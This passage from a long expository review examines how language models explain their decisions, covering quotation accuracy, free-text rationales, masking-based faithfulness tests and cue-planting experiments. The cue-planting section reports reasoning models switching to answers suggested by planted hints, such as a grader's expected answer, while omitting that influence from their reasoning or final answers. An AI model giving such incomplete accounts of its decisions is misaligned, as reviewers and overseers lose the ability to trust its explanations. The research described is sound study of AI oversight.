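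That is plausible, because documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored 91 systems that quote from long illustrated documents, giving credit for any passage that established the same fact as the gold passage. F1 rose from 0.736 to 0.790 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.663 to 0.785 for a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained for the task.

A model may also answer correctly without the gold evidence because it knows from training whether a common medical treatment works, or because it guessed right among three labels. In those cases the document may hold no other evidence, and whatever the model quotes won't justify its answer. The experiment can't separate these cases from ones where the document repeats its evidence. Someone would have to read what the models quoted in place of the gold evidence to tell them apart.

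### Quotations from current models

Models have become much better at copying quotations since GPT-4. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions, using up to ten research articles per question and giving a supporting excerpt for every claim. They checked every excerpt, which is a harder test than asking for one valid quotation per document. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied 93.3% of its excerpts exactly from the lines it cited, compared with 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.2% for GPT-5.4. Much of GPT-5.4's shortfall came from replacing words with an ellipsis. All three models were above 96% after allowing for ellipses and differences in formatting. Mistral Small 4, a smaller model, copied only 41.5% of its excerpts exactly, and more than 14% were at least partly fabricated.

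The newest models do better still. In September 2026 Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 artificial questions about four clinical guidelines. Ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the guideline section it cited. For two cheaper models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only 66.2% and 69.0% of quotations matched.

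Asking another model to confirm a quotation is riskier than running a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models legal passages with citations to the wrong page and tested whether they detected the error. When GPT-5 accepted the wrong page in hard cases where the passage quoted the cited authority word for word, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. In roughly two-thirds of the errors, the models' answers said that the page "expressly states" the point or used similar words.

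Choosing what to quote remains difficult. For *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), Recski, Tóth and colleagues had language processing researchers mark the passages in research papers that answered certain questions. Against these passages, the best language model reached an F1 of 48.7 out of 100, and a small classifier trained for the task reached 53.6. Good passages that the annotators didn't mark may explain some of the shortfall, as they did in *One Fact, Many Places*, but probably not all of it.

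Models also tend to quote too little. Zhang and colleagues used a model to judge whether the quotations supported every detail of each claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with two authors' verdicts. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini did best, at 78.3%. Most of the other claims had partial support. Opus 5 writes longer sentences than some of its competitors, so each quotation has more to support, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

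The missing support was usually in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Telling models to quote support for every point also helped most of them, but some claims still lacked full support.

These were answers to questions, so the percentages don't apply directly to labels, but the same omission could easily mislead someone reviewing a label. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted supports the drug, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't mention when to start.

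## When the reason is not in the text

An extractive explanation can only quote the document, and sometimes the document doesn't contain the reason for a label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that extractive explanations are inevitably inadequate for tasks where this happens.

One comes from CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life with explanations by crowdworkers. It asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The argument for the correct answer goes like this:

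1. These people are eating a hamburger with friends.
2. People who eat with friends usually do it to enjoy themselves.
3. So they are trying to have fun.

A model can quote step 1 from the question, but step 2 isn't there, so the crowdworker had to write it: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

The quotation also doesn't help a reviewer spot an error, because a model that wrongly chose "indigestion" could quote the same words. If that model had to write out its reason, it might write that people eat hamburgers in order to feel ill, and anyone could see the mistake. Although the written explanation in the barbecue case hid a false premise, here a reviewer can see the premise only if the model writes it out.

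The other example is from e-SNLI. The description says that a child in a swing laughs as a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the statement to be judged is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", meaning that the description neither entails nor contradicts the statement. A model can quote "child" and "woman", but those words would also fit a mother and daughter. The label depends on the fact that a woman standing behind a child need not be her mother, which the annotator had to add.

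This seems a strong case for abstractive explanations, though it comes from tasks with very short inputs. CoS-E questions average about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) and e-SNLI pairs about 20. A reviewer can read either in seconds, so a quotation would save no time even if it contained the reason.

### What a quotation leaves out

Common knowledge is only one of the things a quotation can lack. Here are four invented cases:

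- Common knowledge: a recipe includes the line "Stir in two spoonfuls of honey", and a model labels it "not vegan". The recipe doesn't mention that honey comes from bees or that vegans avoid it.
- Inference over several passages: one email has Mira landing at 14:10, another puts the drive to the harbour at 75 minutes, and a timetable lists the last ferry at 15:00. The model refutes the claim that she can catch it. Quotations supply all three figures, but not the sum, which has her arriving at 15:25.
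- Counting: a model supports the claim that a boat went out exactly three times in May, and quotes three entries from the logbook. The entries show that it went out at least three times. They can't show that there was no fourth trip.
- Absence: a tenancy agreement never mentions pets, so the model labels the claim "The agreement bans pets" as "not stated". It has nothing to quote.

Most reviewers would fill in the fact about honey without noticing that it was missing. The ferry case takes a little work, but a reviewer with the three quotations can do the arithmetic or check the model's. Such cases take more work when a system draws on many sources. The best explanation here is a written sentence beside the quotations.

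Reasons that depend on counting or absence are easy to express in a written explanation but harder to check. "The agreement has no clause about pets" states the reason exactly, but to confirm it the reviewer has to search the whole agreement, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save. If the model added that clauses 4 and 9 cover the use of the flat and mention only noise and smoking, the reviewer would know where to start, though the reason would still not be easy to check.

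### Reading the explanation without the input

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a written explanation is sufficient, meaning that a reader can get the label from it without the input. As readers, they used copies of T5-Base, a small language model with 220 million parameters. They trained one copy to predict the correct label from the human-written explanation alone, with the answer options added for CoS-E, and another to predict it from the explanation and the input together. CoS-E has three options per question in v1.0 and five in v1.11.

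The table gives the readers' accuracy in per cent, including that of a reader that saw only the input. It also gives results for explanations written by another copy of T5-Base. The bottom row is derived from differences that the paper reports.

| What the reader saw | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Human explanation only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
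| Human explanation and input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Model's explanation only | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Model's explanation and input | 90.09 | 62.95 | 55.69 |

Adding the input to the human explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point on e-SNLI, 6 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12 on v1.11, so the CoS-E explanations often weren't sufficient on their own. The remark about a good time, for example, is meant to complement the question about the hamburger, and a reader who hasn't seen the question has to guess what it was. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gap on e-SNLI to its instructions, which asked annotators for self-contained explanations. The wording of the explanations probably helps too, because a phrase like "does not imply" strongly suggests the label "neutral".

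Reviewers of e-SNLI still need to read the input, even though the reader that saw only the human explanations did almost 7 points better than the one that saw only the sentences. The explanations can't be better evidence about the sentences than the sentences themselves, but their writers knew the correct label and argued for it, so a reader could work out the label from the argument.

An explanation can mislead its reader when the model that wrote it is wrong. The T5 model that wrote the explanations in the lower rows also gave labels, and it got 90.81%, 64.84% and 55.61% of them right. A reader with only its explanations scored slightly below each of those figures, as one would expect if it was mostly recovering the writer's label, mistakes included. Adding the input hardly helped, and the reader would have done better with the input alone. This is partly a result of its training, in which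 every explanation supported the right answer. A person who has mostly seen good explanations might come to rely on them just as much.

An explanation without its input can even be ambiguous about the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite an example from the e-SNLI paper, "A woman is not a person", which could explain either "entailment" or "contradiction" depending on the input sentences.

The hamburger explanation is also better than most in CoS-E. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), one author sorted all 1,221 explanations in the v1.11 development set by hand, and colleagues checked a sample. About 88% added no background knowledge, and only about half of those gave away the answer. One crowdworker's explanation of why a person would like a large house was "This word is most relevant." Some of the 12-point gap on v1.11 may therefore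 come from bad explanations, from which we can learn little about what good ones can do.

### Whether the label and the explanation belong together

A model that writes both a label and an explanation might produce each independently of the other, even if both look right. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this and applied them to the T5 model that writes both.

In the robustness test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model. If noise ruins the labels but not the explanations, or the reverse, the two can't be closely connected. They scored the explanations by how much they improved another model's accuracy when added to the input. On CoS-E v1.0, both labels and explanations held up until the noise reached a variance of 15, and had broken down at 20. For the hamburger question, the model at variance 10 still answered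 "have fun" and explained that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

The other test asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. The importance of input word i is

importance(i) = Σₖ ‖∇ₓᵢ ℓₖ‖₁

where xᵢ is the list of numbers representing that word and ℓₖ is the model's score for the k-th word it writes. The gradient ∇ measures how much a tiny change in xᵢ would change that score, and the bars add up the absolute sizes of its components. Summing over the words of the label gives each input word's importance for the label, and summing over the words of the explanation gives its importance for the explanation. The researchers then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the label, retrained the model, and found that its explanations got worse than when they had hidden random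 words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also damaged the labels.

T5 passed both tests on all three datasets, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. In the barbecue case, the removal and its explanation come from the same misreading, so hiding "b****" would probably make both disappear.

Association also does not prove that the explanation is faithful. T5 wrote its label before the explanation, so it could have reached the label in some other way and then generated a justification to match. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept this, and say their tests check necessary but not sufficient properties of a faithful explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which an explanation counts as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. According to the paper's title, explanations by language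 models do help. That is useful to know about a model, but it does not show that the model's answers are correct, since an observer could predict mistakes just as well.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of association. The READER model is a small model that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and it writes its reasons before its verdict. It learned first from 19,684 GPT-5 explanations, all of which ended in the right verdict, and then from 77,103 texts with labels only. It was right on 95.3% of the test set, while the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right on 73.1% of a sample of the same texts.

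To test whether the explanations matched the verdicts, Su and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict READER's verdict from its explanation alone. The classifier was right 99.97% of the time when READER's verdict was correct and 98.90% when it was wrong. With the words "AI" and "human" removed from the explanations, it still recovered 97.80% of the wrong verdicts. Su and colleagues note that alignment is weaker when READER is wrong, but a one-point difference is too small to be much use to a reviewer. READER's explanations support its wrong verdicts almost as clearly as its correct ones, so a reviewer learns nothing from them except the verdict, which READER already states.

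The reasons themselves don't help much. One test text is a short human-written story about a man called Dallas who goes on holiday to Florida. READER classified it as human, partly because of its very simple sentences. GPT-5.2 classified it as AI-generated, and the first reason it gave was also the very simple sentences. READER is inconsistent too. It correctly classified both this story and an AI-written film review, but it listed colloquial language as a sign of a human author in the story and as a sign of AI in the review.

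Some of READER's reasons are false. It correctly identified a cat food review as AI-generated, but the reason it gave was that the review praised taste while emphasising convenience, and the review mentions neither. For another text, it gave as a reason the repetition of a phrase that occurs only once. A reviewer with the text could catch these errors, though here that would mean doubting a correct verdict.

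Quotations alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can quote a simple sentence, but the text can't show that simple sentences point to an AI author. That premise has to come from outside the text, as in the hamburger question. But few people know which habits of style distinguish current models from human writers, whereas everyone knows why people eat with friends. An abstractive explanation can supply a missing premise, but it only helps with verification if the reviewer can independently judge whether the premise is true.

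### Do written explanations help people?

The early results were discouraging. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's explanation, and answer again. An explanation counted as useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right. By that standard, 20.30% of GPT-3's explanations were useful on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background facts, and 16.06% on OBQA, a set of science questions.

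These figures understate how useful the explanations were. On StrategyQA, people answered correctly both before and after reading the explanation in 53.93% of cases, so those explanations could not count as useful. In the remaining cases, people answered correctly after reading 44% of the time, compared with only 23% on OBQA.

Useful explanations weren't always true, either. One model in the study generated an explanation for whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It said the movement began in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. People who read this changed their answer to "yes", which is correct, so the explanation counted as useful.

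Sun and colleagues compared T5's explanations with human ones on 120 commonsense questions. For ECQA, a more careful successor to CoS-E, annotators found background knowledge in about 63% of the human explanations and 42% of T5's.

The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to current systems. The GPT-3 model in the study by Joshi and colleagues got only 60% of the StrategyQA questions right, so its explanations often supported the wrong answer. The finding that models write less informative explanations than people also looks out of date. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which concerns unusual outcomes in images, explanations by language models scored 3.46 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 2.29 for human ones. Specific explanations aren't necessarily useful or true, though. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* found that human explanations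 still helped classifiers more on e-SNLI, but some of that advantage may come from how clearly those explanations reveal the label.

A model can now write an explanation without losing accuracy. Writing explanations lowered T5's accuracy by about 4 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 6 on v1.11. READER, which writes its reasons first, was one point more accurate with them than without.

Explanations are better written now, but they still mislead people. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* counted people who stayed wrong together with people who abandoned a right answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design but counts abandoned right answers separately. It reports that all but one of the models tested caused a non-trivial amount of this harm.

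Arguments can sway people even about common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for and against answers to 100 everyday questions, and people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. An argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right ones, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. With an argument in favour, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on one dataset and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the other. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may reflect different raters.

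In that experiment people could judge the answers for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who mostly couldn't. High school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of which were wrong. There were 25 people in each group. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy rates in the paper:

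| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76 | 55 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

The results do not clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 2 to 6 points could easily be due to chance. People who saw the reasoning trace were also right just as often overall (60.4%) as those who saw both sides.

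In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, arguments on both sides did not help. These arguments reduced the gap between right and wrong answers to 0.97 and 1.46 points. An argument against an answer may help people who would otherwise be guessing, but it can give people who already know the answer a reason to doubt it.

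## Whether the quoted words drove the decision, and what it costs to find out

A model can quote a sentence that supports its label without having relied on it, as in the version of the footbridge case where the label depended on the word "throughout". Asking the model what it relied on only produces more generated text, but a researcher can test this by changing the input and checking whether the label changes.

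### Removing the quotation

*ERASER* defines two measures that work this way:

comprehensiveness = p(label | input) − p(label | input without the quotation)

sufficiency = p(label | input) − p(label | quotation alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it originally chose. Wiegreffe and colleagues called an explanation sufficient if a separate reader could infer the label from it. In *ERASER*, the reader is the model that made the decision.

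Suppose a model labels a film review "negative" with probability 0.95 and quotes the sentence "I checked my watch every five minutes." Without that sentence, the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only that sentence, the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good, because higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. The prediction seems to have depended mostly on this sentence.

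Other results would call for other readings:

| p without the quotation | p with the quotation alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 | The model needed the quotation and little else |
| 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | The quotation was enough, but so was the rest of the review |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | The model needed the quotation together with other words |
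| 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.50 | The quotation played little part |

An apt quotation that the model didn't use would produce the second row. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, takes this combination to mean that the quoted spans justify the label but the model could have predicted it from other cues. But a repetitive review would produce the same row. If the critic also wrote "I have never been so bored", the model could use both sentences, and removing either one would still make little difference.

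The scores also need a baseline, since deleting any words might lower the model's confidence. For a film review classifier in *ERASER*, average comprehensiveness was 0.06 for random words and 0.19 for the words LIME picked. It was 0.13 for words with high attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it combines them. These words matched the human annotations better than LIME's did, so they gave a more plausible but less faithful explanation.

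Both measures have a weakness because a review with words removed is unlike the text the model learned from. If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. A model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The training data never included a lone mask symbol, so the model's output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. The comprehensiveness score then compares the model's learned response to the word with a largely arbitrary response to the mask.

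Their remedy is to train the model on masked copies of its texts as well as the originals. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and changed the scores a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations from one search method fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. Retraining also changes the model, so the whole drop can't be attributed to strange inputs, but they probably inflated the original score. People who use a model through an API usually can't retrain it this way.

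*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer test than deleting whole words. It randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and the word's importance determines how many. The test requires access to the model's internals.

Another option is to have the model rewrite the text so that its own label changes, since a rewritten review still reads like a review. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how often this works, and finds that each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the success rate. But a successful rewrite doesn't show which words drove the original decision, because turning praise into complaint would change the label of any competent classifier, whichever words it had relied on in the original.

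### Film reviews and reports of forced labour

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) applied a masking test to four open models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In one task, the models labelled English, Danish and Italian sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they decided whether each of a set of news articles showed a given sign of forced labour, such as abuse of vulnerability or physical and sexual violence. People had already marked the evidence in both sets of texts.

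After labelling a text, the models had to pick out the words that supported the label. At first they returned about 80% of the words in the film reviews, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models to return no more words than people had marked in each review. This made the comparison fairer, but a system in real use wouldn't know how many words people had marked.

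Brandl and Eberle compared both sets of words with a third, chosen using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the score the model gave its label and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every input word has a share. They kept the words with the largest shares, again as many as people had marked.

They measured agreement between the sets with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

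κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each mark 6 words in a 20-word review, with 4 words in common. They agree on those 4 and on the 12 words that neither marked, so observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. If each had marked 6 words at random, expected agreement would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

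Three of the four models did about this well or slightly better on the English reviews, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.60. Mixtral reached only 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was lower for forced labour, ranging from 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which has more distinctive vocabulary. The models also had trouble labelling abuse of vulnerability, answering between 39% and 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The words LRP selected showed almost no agreement with either the human annotations or the models' choices.

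Brandl and Eberle then masked each set of words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. The three sets were about equally faithful overall, and the best one varied with the model and the task. On this evidence, the words a model chooses itself are no less faithful than those chosen by a method based on its internal signals, and people find them much easier to accept.

But the words that people marked did just as well, even though the annotators knew nothing about what happened inside the models. Perhaps the models rely on roughly the words that people would choose, or perhaps the test is not sensitive enough to tell good explanations from mediocre ones. Masking the words selected by LRP had a limited effect. Brandl and Eberle found that the tokens with the most relevance were typically in the instructions, for example in the definition of the sign of forced labour,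 which would limit the effect of removing words from the article.

The models also explained only their correct labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether their explanations were equally faithful for wrong labels, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

### A different result after fine-tuning

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, included the wrong labels and came to a less favourable conclusion. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on e-SNLI, on claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and on short biographies of medical professionals, labelled by occupation. They measured the flip rate, the percentage of texts whose label changes when the chosen words are masked.

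At first, the test hardly worked on e-SNLI and FEVER because the models were bad at the tasks. On e-SNLI, both Llama models answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Masking every word of the sentence pair never changed Llama 2's label, so no explanation of that label could have scored well. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this is partly why earlier studies reached inconsistent conclusions about faithfulness.

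They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of each task. These are the flip rates on e-SNLI afterwards, in per cent:

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Chosen by the best gradient method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

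The gradient methods, which are similar to the importance measure in the T5 experiment, did far better than the models' own choices of words. For Mistral and Llama 3, masking the words the model listed changed the label less often than masking random words. That comparison is a little unfair because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. The gradient methods also did better on the other two datasets, but by smaller margins.

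Fine-tuning may account for some of the disagreement with Brandl and Eberle, who used the models as released. It teaches a model to give better labels without teaching it to give better explanations. On e-SNLI, the match between Llama 3's chosen words and the human annotations dropped from an F1 of 43 to 30 after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can't account for all of the disagreement, because all three models were already good at the medical biographies without it, with accuracy between 83% and 90%. Even there, the best gradient method beat the model's own words for Mistral (30% against 19%) and Llama 2 (37% against 21%). For Llama 3, the model's own words did better (37% against 29%).

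It is reasonable to treat a model's quotations as faithful only after testing that model on that task, and testing it again after fine-tuning. All these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models are better at changing their own labels, which suggests that current ones might do better, but that finding comes from a different test.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests of this kind don't suit explanations that a language model writes about itself. The same model can give different labels and explanations for the same input on different runs, and asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Researchers can partly address this by using the same prompt throughout and measuring how often the label changes when nothing is masked. If 12% of labels changed without masking, a 15% flip rate with masking would be weak evidence that the masked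 words drove the decision.

### Planting a cue

Masking doesn't work for written explanations, so researchers usually plant something in the input that ought not to matter, and check whether the explanation mentions it. The test goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B.
2. The researcher asks again, with an added remark that an expert believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, the remark probably caused the change.
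4. The researcher reads the explanation to see whether it gives the remark as a reason.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They biased the prompts in several ways, such as by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' reasoning left out influences that had systematically changed their answers. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Reasoning models, which are further trained to write a long trace before they answer, are a more demanding case. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in 2025. According to Young's later account of both studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

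*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. The questions covered university subjects and graduate-level science, and every cue pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to that answer after reading a textual cue. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

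The type of cue mattered too:

| Cue | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 |

These rates are higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that reasoning has become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% in the later one. Young attributes this to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

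The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the standard used. Young also searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. This method found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% when Claude judged. The keyword search counts any reference to what the professor believes, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor but claim to have worked out the answer independently, in which case the keyword search counts it as an acknowledgment and Claude does not.

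A reviewer may also never see the reasoning. In a rougher check based on keywords alone, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. Some of the gap may arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and omit most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, a reviewer who sees only the answer can miss the model's mention of the cue.

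Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that a missing cue makes an explanation unfaithful. Any explanation in words has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, so one that omits the cue may be incomplete but accurate in what it does include. They ran the cue test on three small models, which failed it at least 80% of the time, and then put the failed explanations through two other tests:

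- They replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. In many settings this happened for more than 20% of the explanations, and for one model and cue it reached 60%.
- They altered the model's weights so that it "unlearned" one reasoning step at a time. If its answer changed, that step had reflected something the model used. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test in this way had such a step.

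Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was about 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. They take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, since a model that sometimes mentions the cue is evidently able to. When the cue was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance that one would mention it.

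Their distinction is sound, but it gives little reassurance to someone checking a decision, who normally gets one explanation, not 16. An omission can also do as much harm as a falsehood, as it did when the explanation of the comment removal left out the barbecue. If the model answered D because a professor supposedly preferred D, an explanation that gives five accurate steps about chemistry but doesn't mention the professor will mislead its reader.

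Some evidence is more favourable to written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, and reports that they raised the observer's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations from the best models corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. So an explanation can contain information about how a model decides and still omit an influence that changed the answer.

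### What each method costs

The methods differ in what they require before they can explain anything, and in how much computing each explanation takes:

| Method | Special training | Access needed | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor | Yes, for each task | Full control of the model | One pass through the extractor and one through the classifier |
| LIME | No | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs |
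| Gradient-based attribution | No | Weights | From one forward and one backward pass to hundreds of each |
| Prompting | No | Text in, text out | One call, which can also produce the label |

A trained extractor takes little computation to run but is hard to build. *ERASER* reports that its BERT-based version of Lei and colleagues' model could not be run on the larger datasets for lack of computing power. On some others, training without human annotations failed, and the extractor's choices had no overlap with what people had marked. But this method guarantees that the classifier sees only the selected words, which the other methods do not.

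Gradient methods need no such training, but they do need the weights, which rules out models available only through an API. LRP also needs special rules for passing relevance back through each type of layer, which take work to implement. The simpler gradient methods often highlight scattered words that make little sense to a reader. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, get whole passages out of an ordinary classifier by searching for the mask that minimises

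−L(kept text) + L(removed text) + Ω₁ + Ω₂

where L is the model's score for the label, such as its log-probability. The first two terms reward a passage that is enough for the label and leaves no evidence behind, which are the properties that *ERASER* measures. Ω₁ penalises long selections, and Ω₂ favours connected ones. The method saves training a special extractor, but it has to adjust the mask over many steps for every text.

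LIME costs much more than prompting the model for a quotation, because it runs the model on many altered copies of each document. Suppose a document is 2,000 tokens long and LIME makes 1,000 copies, replacing each deleted word with a placeholder so that the length stays the same. The model then has to read 2 million tokens to explain one label. With prompting, the model reads the document once, which it must do anyway to give a label, and writes about 40 more tokens for the quotation. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, LIME's copies cost $2 per document and the quotation costs $0.0002. For 10,000 documents, the totals are $20,000 for LIME and $2 for the quotations.

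Hase and colleagues give another reason to doubt that LIME is worth this much computation. With about 1,000 model runs per explanation, trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave better sufficiency scores than LIME in 9 out of 10 comparisons.

Prompting uses few tokens because it doesn't test what the model relied on. A masking test can partly check this with two more calls, one with the quotation removed from the document and one with the quotation alone. In this example, the two calls add about 2,000 input tokens, a thousandth of what LIME needs. If the API doesn't supply probabilities, the test can still show whether the label changes. A platform could run the test on every decision and send a person the cases where removing the quotation made no difference, though in some of those the reason would just be that the document repeats itself.

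Planting cues isn't expensive either. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude judge all 10,276 explanations, or about half a cent each. But the test detects only influences that someone thought to plant. It describes how a model tends to behave, and can't show whether an unknown cue affected the decision a reviewer is looking at.

### What a reviewer can judge without knowing the cause

Elbakian and Carton reply, in line with their idea of external faithfulness, that a reviewer can still judge whether a quotation supports the label even if it didn't produce the label. This seems right for checking a single decision. If an article reports that an employer confiscated workers' passports, and the model quotes that sentence as evidence of forced labour, the label is justified however the model arrived at it.

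The reply doesn't cover bias, which may be invisible in any one decision. Suppose the model relies partly on the country's name. It flags an article about confiscated passports in one country and quotes the right sentence, but doesn't flag an article about the same practice in another. A reviewer who checks the flagged articles will find good quotations but never see the articles the model missed. To find the bias, someone would have to swap the country names and rerun the model, or compare its labels with human labels for each country.

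Hidden cues cause a similar problem when people judge a model by its correct decisions. For example, the test articles might contain leftover annotator tags that reveal the answer. The model could use the tags to label every article correctly and still quote a suitable sentence from each. A reviewer could check every quotation without finding a mistake, yet the model might mislabel articles without tags.

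## Five ways to answer from sources, from snippets to free synthesis

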